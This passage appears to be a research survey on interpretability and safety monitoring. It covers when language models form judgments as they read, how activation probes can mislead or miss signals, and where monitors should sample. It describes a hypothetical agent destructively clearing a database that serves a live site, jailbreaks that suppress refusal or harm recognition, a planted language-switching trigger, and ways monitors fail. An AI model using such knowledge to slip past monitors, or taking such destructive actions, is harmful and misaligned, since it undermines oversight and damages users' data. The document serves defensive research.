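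The mechanism doesn't determine how much the model has worked out by the time the request arrives, because a payload can be anything the earlier token holds. In the running example, the address might be the staging site and the payload the fact that its database also serves the live site. The request to clear staging would supply the pointer, and the model would infer the danger afterwards. But the payload could also be a warning the model had already stored, which attention would fetch in the same way.

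Some of the stories also state whether one character can see the other's actions. If Carla sees Bob pour the beer, her beliefs change. The model gives a separate label to the sentence about what a character can see. At around layers 24 to 31, it uses that label at the question and answer tokens to retrieve information about the observed character. The researchers are less certain what this lookback retrieves, but the model seems to combine the two facts at the question. This is the closest parallel in these experiments to combining a note with a later request.

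Later work has found similar mechanisms in other settings, along with some alternatives. Tang and colleagues studied sentences that add objects to a box and traced a chain of attention heads that resembles a lookback. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes a pointer that refers directly to the item to retrieve rather than to its place in the order. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports a route that reaches the same stored value without any lookback. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) reports that the signal that marks a false belief also responds when a photograph or a program's state no longer matches the world. Outdated program state is much closer to what an agent handles than a story about drinks is.

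### When answers form in arithmetic

Arithmetic, unlike the box puzzles and stories, requires the model to produce an answer that isn't already in the text. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three examples in the prompt showed the model how to write out its steps before answering, which is known as chain of thought. For every token, layer and variable, the researchers trained a linear probe on 10,000 problems to predict the variable's value. They tested each probe on 2,000 more problems, which shared no sums with the training problems, and treated a value as computed once accuracy passed 90%.

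In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes on the problem itself predicted B correctly in 50.5% of cases and A in 17.9%. Once the model was writing its steps, probes predicted both perfectly. Even when the problem began with "A = 2 + 3", so that the model could work out everything from left to right, accuracy for A reached only 49.2% before the written steps. Probes could read a value immediately when the problem stated it outright, as in "B = 2". Accuracy for a variable that the answer did not require never passed 44%, even during the written steps. In eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, probe accuracy also passed the threshold only after the model had started writing.

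The 50.5% for B is still well above guessing. Five of the nine models had the same accuracy for A, 17.8%, which is probably what a probe gets by always choosing the most common digit. Qwen2.5-7B therefore seems to have partly worked out 2 + 3 while reading, but it did not use the result. Replacing the activations at "B = 2 + 3" in the problem barely changed the value of B that the model later wrote, but replacing them at the same equation in the written steps did change it. Some other model families relied weakly on the problem's activations.

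A passage in the 2024 version of *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* stated that models solve simple subproblems on first reading but do not reuse the answers. The published version concludes that models have not derived an answer at that point. The measurements for Qwen2.5-7B are almost the same in both versions, and they fit best with the model doing some of the computation as it reads and then not using the results. A monitor that sampled activations from the problem text would sometimes read the right value, but that value would have little effect on the model's behavior.

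These models had a good reason to put off the calculation, since the examples showed that they would be able to write out the steps. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested problems such as 42 + 20 − 15 where the model had to answer at once. A model could add the first two numbers at the second number's token and leave only the last operation for the end. To test whether Llama-3-8B needs to do this, they replaced the tokens' activations up to about the middle of the network with averages that kept each token's own number but removed information about the others. They then let only the final token attend to the rest, and only for two layers. On sums of three numbers, this restricted model correctly answered 99.5% of the problems that the full model solved, so Llama-3-8B can do the whole sum at the final token. The restricted model did worse on some other operations, scoring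 71% on multiplying two numbers, so the result may not hold for all arithmetic.

### The cost of waiting

If the model waits until the end to do this work, it has only a limited number of layers to find the facts and draw a conclusion. Two papers from 2024 described how this can fail.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied questions that need two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and then to Yoko Ono. The researchers used a technique called Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what the activation represents. When LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the intermediate answer first appeared at "Imagine" at about layer 8 of 40, on average, and the final answer at the last token at about layer 17. In most of the models they tested, the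 intermediate answer appeared later when the model was wrong. In LLaMA 3 8B, for example, it appeared at about layer 12 instead of 9.

Biran and colleagues proposed that a model can reach an intermediate answer too late, in layers that no longer hold the knowledge for the next step. To test this, they copied activations from a later layer back to an earlier one at the same token, which gave the model extra layers. This "back-patching" corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and token. These figures are generous because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted an answer as corrected if any pair worked. Still, the result shows that the model often had the information it needed, but too deep in the network to use.

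Later studies complicate this account. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that on questions with longer chains of steps, the final answer can be decodable at an earlier layer than the intermediate ones. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate answer appeared at the subject's token at layer 5.6. They concluded that models recall many associated facts at once and select among them later. They saw no such reversal on two-step questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) again found that the intermediate answer forms before the upper layers begin the second step.

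Training can improve two-step reasoning. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) restored it in small models by adding training examples that map each intermediate item to itself. But ordinary training develops the ability slowly. A part of *Physics of Language Models* from November 2026 tested whether models could find a birth year by way of another person, without writing anything down. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. The forty steps between the note and the request in the running example could take up many times that much text.

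Another problem arises because all tokens pass through the layers in parallel. At layer 10, a later token can use only what the model has computed for an earlier token by layer 10, even if a better version appears at layer 30. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) called this a race condition, a programming term for a fault in which two processes run at once but one needs the other to finish first. One of their prompts mentions a fishing rod, then a bank, and asks whether the bank is a geographical feature. If the question's tokens use the model's representation of "bank" before it reflects the riverside meaning, the model may answer as if the bank were a financial institution.

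Lepori and colleagues found that unrelated sentences in the prompt made Gemma 2 9B much less accurate and made "bank" take on the right meaning later. Blocking attention to the clue about the fishing rod lowered accuracy only in the first half of the layers, so whatever the model worked out about "bank" after that came too late to affect the answer. Back-patching, which copies the activation at "bank" from a later layer to an earlier one, improved the answers. It helped even when the researchers held the copied activation fixed over the layers in between, so the benefit came from having the right meaning earlier and not from extra processing. The researchers suggested adding connections that standard transformers lack, from the deep layers of earlier tokens to the early layers of later ones.

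Later words can also overturn the meaning of earlier ones. A reader of "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" first thinks the man hunted the deer. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) found that a trace of this first reading remains in models after the sentence has ruled it out. In 10 of 11 models, the trace was stronger when an earlier sentence had made the deer the man's goal. The model cannot revise its activations at "the deer", so a probe there would keep returning the abandoned reading.

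For a monitor, the worst consequence of these failures is that the probe fails together with the model. If the agent clears the staging database because it never connected the request with the note, there is no judgment of danger at P2 or P3 for a probe to find. Late sampling works better when the model recognises the danger and goes ahead anyway.

Written reasoning relieves both problems, because each new token passes through all the layers from the start. If the model reaches a conclusion too deep in the network at one token, it can write that conclusion down, and later tokens can use it from their first layer. In an agent that reasons before it acts, the judgment may therefore first appear after P3, in the reasoning before the command at P4.

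### Unnamed risks and newer models

In nearly all of these experiments, the request repeats a name from the earlier text, such as "Box 1" or "Carla". Tang and colleagues suspect that this makes tracking less likely, since the model can always go back and find the name. They contrast their results with earlier work in which small models trained specifically to follow a series of rearrangements did combine the changes step by step across layers. In the running example, both the note and the request mention staging, so a lookback has something to match. If the user had asked the agent to free up space on the test server, the model would have to match the request to the note by meaning. These experiments do not show how well it would do so, or test whether a model retrieves a risk that no sentence states.

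The experiments also concern answers that depend on several separate pieces of text, so they are compatible with Waldis and colleagues' results on self-contained texts. The note about the shared database is more like one line of a box puzzle than a self-contained text.

Another limitation is that nearly all the models whose internals researchers studied in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and some could barely do the task. After a single change to a box, CodeLlama-13B listed its contents correctly in only 5% of cases, or 13% when the researchers left out empty boxes. Llama-3.1-70B reached 29%, and 91% when the prompt included two worked examples, but the probing experiments used prompts without examples. A model may lack a running record simply because it cannot do the task. The larger model also made fewer of the errors that the remove tag predicts, so its method may differ somewhat.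 The evidence for lookbacks is stronger in this respect, because Prakash and colleagues used only stories for which the models answered correctly and also studied Llama-3.1-405B.

Newer models might prepare more while reading, or they might only have become better at retrieval. Either change would raise their scores on these puzzles. Probing the operation sentences at every layer of a current model, on puzzles it solves reliably, would help distinguish the two.

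## What a probe's success or failure says about when a computation happens

Both sides rely largely on probes, and their first disagreement is over how to interpret them. Suppose a probe at P1 correctly separates notes that make it dangerous to clear the staging database from notes that don't. A supporter of read-time computation would conclude that the model worked out the danger as it read. A sceptic would reply that the model only stored some facts and the probe combined them into a judgment. If the probe fails, the two can disagree about whether the model has no judgment at P1 or the probe missed it.

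### Decodable, computed and used

The claim that a model judges the note as it reads combines three claims: a probe can decode the danger at P1, the model computed it there, and the model later uses what it stored. Each of these can be true without the one after it.

A probe can decode a property at a position where the model has not computed it. Suppose the activation at P1 separately encodes two facts as 0 or 1: whether the two sites share a database (s) and whether one of them is live (v). Clearing staging is dangerous only if both are 1. A linear probe that computes s + v − 1.5 gives 0.5 when both are 1 and a negative score otherwise. It predicts the danger perfectly, although the model never combined the two facts.

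Different notes can guard against this. Each note could say that the databases are shared or that they are separate, then add either that this is still true or that the opposite is now true. Clearing staging is dangerous if the databases were shared and still are, or if they were separate and no longer are. A weighted sum of those two facts can't classify all four combinations correctly, so a linear probe that did would be good evidence that the model had combined them.

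A model can also compute something without using it. In Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B had partly worked out 2 + 3 while reading the problem, but replacing the activations that held this partial result barely changed what it later wrote.

A single probe can mix information that the model uses with information that it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and studied a probe for the truth of factual statements. To see what the probe relied on, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many simpler features. Only about 12% of the features that most influenced the probe were also among those that most influenced the model's answer. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only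 the probe relied on and 1% for random features. On held-out data, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller (12.2% against 8.5%), so the probe-only features had some effect on the answers.

### How a probe can succeed on its own

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task from almost any input that identifies the words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Its probes predicted whether each word in a sentence was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The model cannot have computed these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus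 its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the neural network can memorise nearly all of the random labels, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which activations look best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The word may just be easier to identify from the first layer. Similarly, the sampling position with the highest accuracy may not be where the model best represents danger.

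*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language, because a word's control label never changes, while its real label depends on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb). Control tasks are also limited as evidence about timing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property. But the probe that adds up s and v could be highly selective, because it memorises nothing, and still do the last step of the inference itself.

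A study that compares sampling positions also needs a control for position. An agent's dangerous actions tend to come late in a run, so a probe could score well by recognising late tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from written reasoning can recover a correct answer when patched into the model. Earlier activations succeed more often, so these probes could also have relied on position. To control for this, the study trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

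A probe can succeed by picking up surface cues, so it should be compared with a baseline that uses only the text. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, probed five models for factors that affect blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally or could have foreseen the harm. They compared the probes with a classifier that used only word counts, giving rarer words more weight. The probes did better than the classifier at most layers in the three larger models, but less consistently in the two smallest. If word counts predict danger as well as the activations at P1 do, the probe's success doesn't show that the model made any judgment there.

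### The final answer or the next word

Even a probe that passes these checks may be detecting a signal other than the one its developer intended. When a model reasons in text, the activation before each word must carry the information needed to produce that word. If that word is the final answer, a probe that seems to detect the model's decision may be detecting only the next word.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two. They gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers and had it write out its reasoning. Just before the reasoning first mentioned a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict that candidate and another, of the same design, to predict the final answer. They used only runs in which the model eventually answered correctly and had not yet named the right candidate, so the two targets always differed.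 The probe for the next candidate was right in 96.6% of cases, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right in 22.1%, compared with 18.6%. The difference between the two gains is

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.575. The final answer became decodable only when Qwen3.5-4B was about to write it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before that point, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after.

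The researchers also replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation before another's. The model then wrote the other candidate's name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap.

In another setting, probes predicted the model's final answer better than the next option it would mention. Qwen3-8B reasoned about questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and the probes could draw on all the reasoning up to each token. They beat the baseline by 62.8 percentage points for the final answer and by 23.0 points for the next option. Part of this gap arises because the final answer stays the same throughout a run, while the next option keeps changing. Before the reasoning had referred to any option, the probes already beat the baseline by 40.2 points for the final answer. On questions that the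 model got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

Han and colleagues then tried to find out what had reversed the result by testing two models on both tasks with the same type of probe, but the comparison remained incomplete. On the puzzles, the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably in either model, so there were no valid results for that task. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B showed the same pattern as Qwen3-8B at the shallower of the two layers tested. Qwen3.5-4B therefore showed both patterns, so the choice of model can't be the whole explanation. The settings still differed in the task, the probe, the sampling positions and the use of the model's thinking mode.

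One plausible reason is that a model can often answer an exam question from memory before it starts to reason, but has to work through a puzzle. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on the puzzles when it had to answer directly, so there may have been no answer for an early probe to detect.

The same confusion could affect a danger probe at P4. If the agent writes "this would not destroy live data", the probe may score the activation before "destroy" as dangerous because the model is about to write that word. At P1, a high score may mean only that the model predicts a warning next in the engineer's note. A developer can check for both problems by training a second probe at the same positions to predict the upcoming words.

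### How a probe can miss what the model uses

A model can store information that a probe fails to detect. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger in its training data. Three particular Latin words make the model switch from English to French. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 of 32 gather the trigger at the last token of the prompt, and the signal stays in that token's activations until the last layer turns it into French. Corrupting the token at any layer prevented the switch, though it also impaired the model in general. Yet a probe for French classified the activations as English between about layers 17 and 26.

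The probe had learned from ordinary French and English sentences, so a probe trained on the trigger might have succeeded. The experiment shows that a property can take a different form in the training examples than in the case that matters. For the same reason, a danger probe trained on openly threatening text could miss the danger in the note about the shared database.

A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores in a nonlinear form. For the notes that state a fact and then confirm or reverse it, the activation could contain everything needed to identify the danger. But a linear probe that found only the stated fact and whether it was reversed, as two separate features, could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75% on a balanced set.

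A probe may miss information stored in keys and values. Both are projections of the activation, so the information in them is also in the residual stream. But it may be only a small part of the activation, or it may be at a layer the probe doesn't cover, and later tokens can use the keys and values from every layer. Researchers can test this storage directly by moving cache entries from one run to another. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports this test for filler tokens and finds that the model's answer depends on the cache entries at those tokens.

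Sometimes a probe fails because it trained badly, as happened in Han and colleagues' matched comparison. In their diagnostic for Qwen3.5-4B on the puzzles, only 2 of 12 probes for the next candidate improved on their training data. The researchers treated this as a failure of the probes and drew no conclusion about the model.

To test the probe's sensitivity for their main puzzle result, they added the correct candidate's own vector to the activations and retrained the probe for the final answer. Its accuracy rose from 22.1% to 97.5% with the full vector, 31.7% with a tenth of it, and 24.9% with a thirtieth. The probe would have detected even a fairly weak signal of that form, though perhaps not one in another form. A danger probe's failure at P1 would be much more informative after a similar check.

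### Layers, tokens and training steps

"When" can refer to a token in the transcript or to a layer in the network, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) is a clear example of layer timing. Llama-3.3-70B played both speakers in 28 conversations about planning a research project. The speakers ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never stated their level, so the model had to infer its partner's expertise from their writing. Okamoto and Sarti read the activation at the last token before the model's turn, which corresponds to P3.

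At layer 8 of 80, a probe identified which of four levels the partner had, with 79% accuracy. By layer 40, accuracy had fallen close to the 25% expected from guessing. A classifier that used surface features, such as sentence length and the rate of questions, reached 32%.

To test whether this information had any effect, Okamoto and Sarti took pairs of conversations in which the partner's expertise differed. They added the difference between the two activations to one of the runs, at a single layer L, and measured how far a probe at the last layer moved towards the other run:

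E(L) = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

Suppose the last-layer probe gives "professor" a 10% probability in the run being changed (the target) and 90% in the other run (the source). If the change raises the target's probability to 50%, E = (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. The measured effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 on. Expertise was easiest to decode where changing it had almost no effect.

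The second half of this result warrants caution. The effect must approach 1 as L nears the last layer, because fewer layers remain to alter the change. The last-layer probe also measures expertise in a part of the network where it was hardly decodable. Changes in the late layers replaced about a third of the model's five most probable next words, but the overall shift in its probabilities was tiny. A change at layer 8 may have little effect because the final token then collects the same information again from the partner's messages, which the experiment left unchanged. The study also covers only one model and conversations that the model wrote.

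All these measurements come from one token. They may help a developer choose a layer at P3, but they do not show whether the model assessed its partner while reading the messages or only when its turn came.

Yu and colleagues studied models that reasoned in text before judging how much blame a person deserved. The factors behind blame were slightly easier to decode at the last token of the prompt than at the token where the model gave its judgment, with average accuracies of 73.8% and 71.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. At the judgment token, strengthening or weakening the representation of intention or obligation in the activations moved the judgment in the expected direction in all five models, at the layers 60% and 80% of the way through the network. At the end of the prompt, the same kind of change worked only in some models and layers, mainly in the Llama family. The information was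 present before the models began to reason, but it did not always determine the judgment.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six sizes of the Pythia model at eight points in their training. Probes could read the property of interest almost perfectly from the earliest of these points, but pushing activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training stage. These results concern when a model acquires an ability during training and don't show when it makes a judgment within a transcript.

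### Testing the note about the shared database

The running example can test the three possibilities for P1: that the model stores a conditional conclusion, only the facts, or little beyond the words. The test requires the agent's behaviour to depend on the note, so that it warns the user when the sites share a database and clears staging without comment when they don't. If it does the same in both cases, there is no behaviour for an intervention to change.

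Within each matched set, the transcripts should differ only in the note (shared or separate databases) and the request (clear staging or correct a spelling mistake). The request should vary because a probe may detect the situation rather than the action. The sets also need notes in which sharing is harmless, such as when the other site is a disused demo, and notes that describe a different danger, such as staging holding the only copy of customers' orders. Otherwise, we could not distinguish a probe for sharing from a probe for danger.

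A developer would start by training probes at many layers and at every position from P1 to P4, then testing them on kinds of hazard absent from their training data. Probe scores at P1 should be identical for the two requests, so any difference would mean the setup has an error.

The developer can then move the request ahead of the note, so that the note's tokens can attend to it. If the danger becomes decodable at the note only in this order, the model probably draws the inference only when something makes it relevant. Even so, the change in what can be decoded may be small, since blocking attention to the instruction barely affected what Waldis and colleagues' probes could decode from a text.

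The next step is to remove the danger direction at P1. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and c is the average of w·x for safe notes, the edit is

x′ = x − (w·x − c)w

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8), x = (2, 1) and c = 0.5, then w·x = 2, x′ = (1.1, −0.2) and w·x′ = 0.5. The edit should cover all the note's tokens and layers, because later tokens can draw on any of them. Edits along random directions should serve as a control. If the agent stops warning the user but can still say that the sites share a database, it was probably relying on a stored conclusion. If it can no longer say that they do, the edit removed that fact.

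One way to swap states at P1 is to replace all the note's activations with those from a safe note. This should stop the warnings whichever possibility is true, because it also removes the words. A narrower swap copies only the component along the danger direction into a safe note. If the agent then objects to clearing staging but not to correcting a spelling mistake, and still reports that the databases are separate, it can use a stored conclusion. If it objects to both requests, the direction carries a general sense of alarm.

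Finally, the developer can stop later tokens from attending to earlier ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used this method to test whether a model works out its confidence in an answer only when asked. When the token that reports the confidence could not attend to the question and answer, about 10% of the reports changed, no more than in a control. The model had already stored its confidence at a token just after the answer and was retrieving it from there. Similarly, a developer could let the tokens after the note attend to its last token but not to the rest of it. If the warnings continue, the model had gathered something useful by the end of the note.

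| Test | Conclusion stored at P1 | Only facts stored | Little beyond the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger probe at P1, on new kinds of hazard | Succeeds | Fails, unless the probe combines the facts | Fails, unless the wording gives it away |
| Probe at P1 for sharing, on new wordings | Succeeds | Succeeds | Little better than word counts |
| Request moved before the note | Danger decodable in both orders | Danger may become decodable | Danger may become decodable |
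| Danger direction removed at P1 | Warnings stop, unless the model infers the danger again | Warnings continue | Warnings continue |
| Danger component copied into a safe note | Warnings appear for the clearing request | No warnings, unless the component carries a fact | No warnings |
| All states at P1 swapped for a safe note's | Warnings stop | Warnings stop | Warnings stop |
| Later tokens blocked from the whole note | Warnings stop | Warnings stop | Warnings stop |
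| Later tokens blocked from all but the note's last token | Warnings can continue | Warnings can continue | Warnings stop |

Swapping all the states and blocking the whole note confirm only that the agent's warning depends on the note. They cannot separate the three possibilities, because all three predict the same result. Leaving the last token accessible can identify the case where the model stored little beyond the words, but it cannot distinguish a stored conclusion from a stored set of facts. The best tests for that distinction are removing the danger direction and copying it into a safe note, checking each time what the model still represents about the databases.

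Removing the danger direction may not stop the warnings even if the model did store a conclusion. The probe's direction may not be the one the model uses, as Tiwari and colleagues found for many of their probe's features, or the model may infer the danger again from the facts. Combining two tests helps with the second problem. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images, reports that a patch changed the answer in 99.0% of cases once the researchers had blocked most of the token's access to the image. Similarly, a developer could block later tokens' access to everything except the note's last token and remove the danger direction from that token. If the warnings stop only when both changes are in place, the model had stored a conclusion and could also infer it again from the words.

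## When judgments of harm, refusal and the assistant's own state appear

The two sides also disagree because they often have different properties in mind. A monitor might look for harm in the content itself, for content that makes a later request harmful, or for signs of what the model is about to do. Because attention is causal, these properties cannot all become decodable at the same position.

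| Property | Example | First position with all the relevant text |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the content itself | A web page that tells the agent to leak passwords | The end of that instruction (P1) |
| Harm that depends on a later request | The note that makes it dangerous to clear staging | The end of the request (P2) |
| The model's own coming behaviour | Whether the agent will warn the user or run the command | The end of the request (P2), though the model may decide later |

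Most of the evidence concerns requests that are harmful in themselves. Researchers have tried to separate the model's recognition of harm in these requests from its decision to refuse them.

### Harm at the end of the request, refusal after it

The 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* examined activations at the chat-template tokens after the user's instruction. It found that erasing one direction there stops a model from refusing harmful requests. Other researchers often assumed that this refusal direction also represents harm and used it to detect harmful requests.

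Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested that assumption on chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They had noticed that the models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction, which corresponds to P2, with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the assistant marker at P3.

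Harmful requests that a model refuses and harmless ones that it accepts differ in both harm and refusal, so comparing them cannot separate the two properties. Zhao and colleagues used these two groups only as reference points. They then looked at requests where harm and refusal came apart, because the model had accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. One of their measures for an activation h amounts to

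s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

where μ₁ is the centre of the refused harmful group, μ₂ is the centre of the accepted harmless group, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). If an accepted harmful request has a cosine of 0.7 with μ₁ and 0.5 with μ₂, then s = 0.2, and it lies closer to the harmful group. The mismatched requests moved between the groups from one position to the other.

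| Request | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the assistant marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the request reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the marker reflected how the model would respond.

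The researchers also checked all the other template tokens and the three tokens before P2. According to their online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, only the last token of the instruction sorted both kinds of mismatched request by harm in every model. A monitor that samples a few tokens too early or too late could therefore miss this signal.

This result suggests that a model computes harmfulness at read time when the request itself is harmful. The last token of the instruction cannot attend to the later template token that confirms the user has finished, though punctuation may hint at it. The model therefore judged the request before the signal to reply. However, the harmful text was also the request, so the experiment does not show whether a model would make the same judgment about a document it reads for some other purpose.

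The pattern at the marker could also arise because the model misjudged the mismatched requests, in which case the activations there would still reflect the model's judgment of harm. This seems unlikely, because the model would have to judge these requests correctly at P2 and wrongly a few tokens later. Zhao and colleagues tested this possibility by steering the model, which means adding a direction to its activations and observing what it does.

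### Steering the model's judgment

The harmfulness direction runs from the centre of the harmless group to the centre of the harmful group at P2. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request made the models refuse, so refusals were not enough to distinguish the two directions.

The researchers then designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

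The unchanged answer is weak evidence on its own, because "No" is a refusal word that the refusal direction would favour anyway. The result for a harmful request is more informative. The normal answer was "Certainly", and Zhao and colleagues report that adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". If that direction represented harm, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly". The direction seems to favour words of refusal whatever the question is.

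Later work supports the separation of harm and refusal, but its steering results are less clear. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the question task on two newer models. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. However, when the added vectors all had the same length and a random direction served as a control, the harmfulness direction reversed none of Llama's answers, so the newer causal evidence comes only from Qwen.

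Several studies have compared the directions for harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between them in Llama 2. Reblitz-Richardson found 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found no more than 0.10 at any layer of a multilingual model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the directions were separate in five model families, but that the separation varied by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers.

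A low cosine does not prove that two directions represent different concepts. Llorente-Saguer's two probes for harmful intent also pointed in quite different directions, although they differed only in the tokens they used. A high cosine can also be misleading. When Reblitz-Richardson took the harm and refusal directions from the instruction's last token in GPT-OSS-20B, their cosine was 0.977, largely because the examples used to find them overlapped. The mismatched requests are better evidence than the angles because they separate harm from refusal in the data.

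A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests may be detecting vocabulary. In an informal research post, Maruyama and Pace followed harm directions through 39 stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B. The directions reached an AUROC of about 0.9 near the start, when the model had learned too little to judge anything. After the researchers had the test requests reworded, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, while the fully trained model still scored highly. The trained model therefore represents more than particular words, but a high score on ordinary test data cannot show this.

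### What training adds

Harm recognition and refusal also seem to arise at different stages of training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* compared 18 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts before that stage, and post-training did not make this systematically easier.

The study measured refusal by converting the residual stream into next-word scores and comparing the scores for refusal words with those for compliance words. Each layer's MLP shifts this balance towards or away from refusal. After post-training, the MLPs in all 18 models shifted the balance further towards refusal for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The final quarter of the layers contributed a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive effect, up from 23%.

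Reblitz-Richardson found a similar contrast in OLMo-3. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining, and post-training only rotated it. The refusal direction, however, had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the base model.

Refusal may appear at the template tokens because they come before every reply in post-training, which makes them a convenient place to prepare one. These tokens have little special significance in a base model. Harm recognition helps to predict ordinary text, which has no such token to mark where a judgment is needed.

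The tokens before the reply may also hold less detail about the content. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the control token where the template switches to the reply varied along the equivalent of only 9 to 15 directions in four models. In three of them, the figure for content tokens at the same layers was above 33. Some narrowing is expected because the control token is always the same, while content tokens differ. A monitor that needs to identify the kind of harm may still do better at the end of the request than at the control token.

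### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned their finding into a monitor called Latent Guard. It reads the activations that encode harm and checks whether a request lies closer to the harmful or the harmless group. It can therefore flag a harmful request that the model is about to accept and identify a harmless one that the model is about to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model trained to classify unsafe text. The tests included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but only those that had succeeded. On jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, they report that Latent Guard was right 75% of the time with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. The two performed about equally well on the other kinds of jailbreak.

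The 75% figure is for one model and one kind of attack, where the difference was especially large. Every persuasion prompt was harmful, so the figure is the share of these prompts the monitor caught. It does not measure how many harmless requests the monitor would flag at the same threshold.

Latent Guard also withstood an attack on the model itself, which would have removed the signal a refusal monitor relies on. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions changed their behaviour but hardly changed the harm signal at the end of the request.

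Chua and colleagues found that some successful jailbreaks suppress refusal but leave harm recognition intact, while others suppress harm recognition before the reply begins. Latent Guard could catch the first type but would probably miss the second. With both types, signs of harm appeared as the model wrote its reply, although they were weaker for one type. The reply is new text, and at P4 the model can recognise harm in it that it missed in the request. A probe on the prompt's final token runs too early to use this signal.

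### When the model decides to refuse

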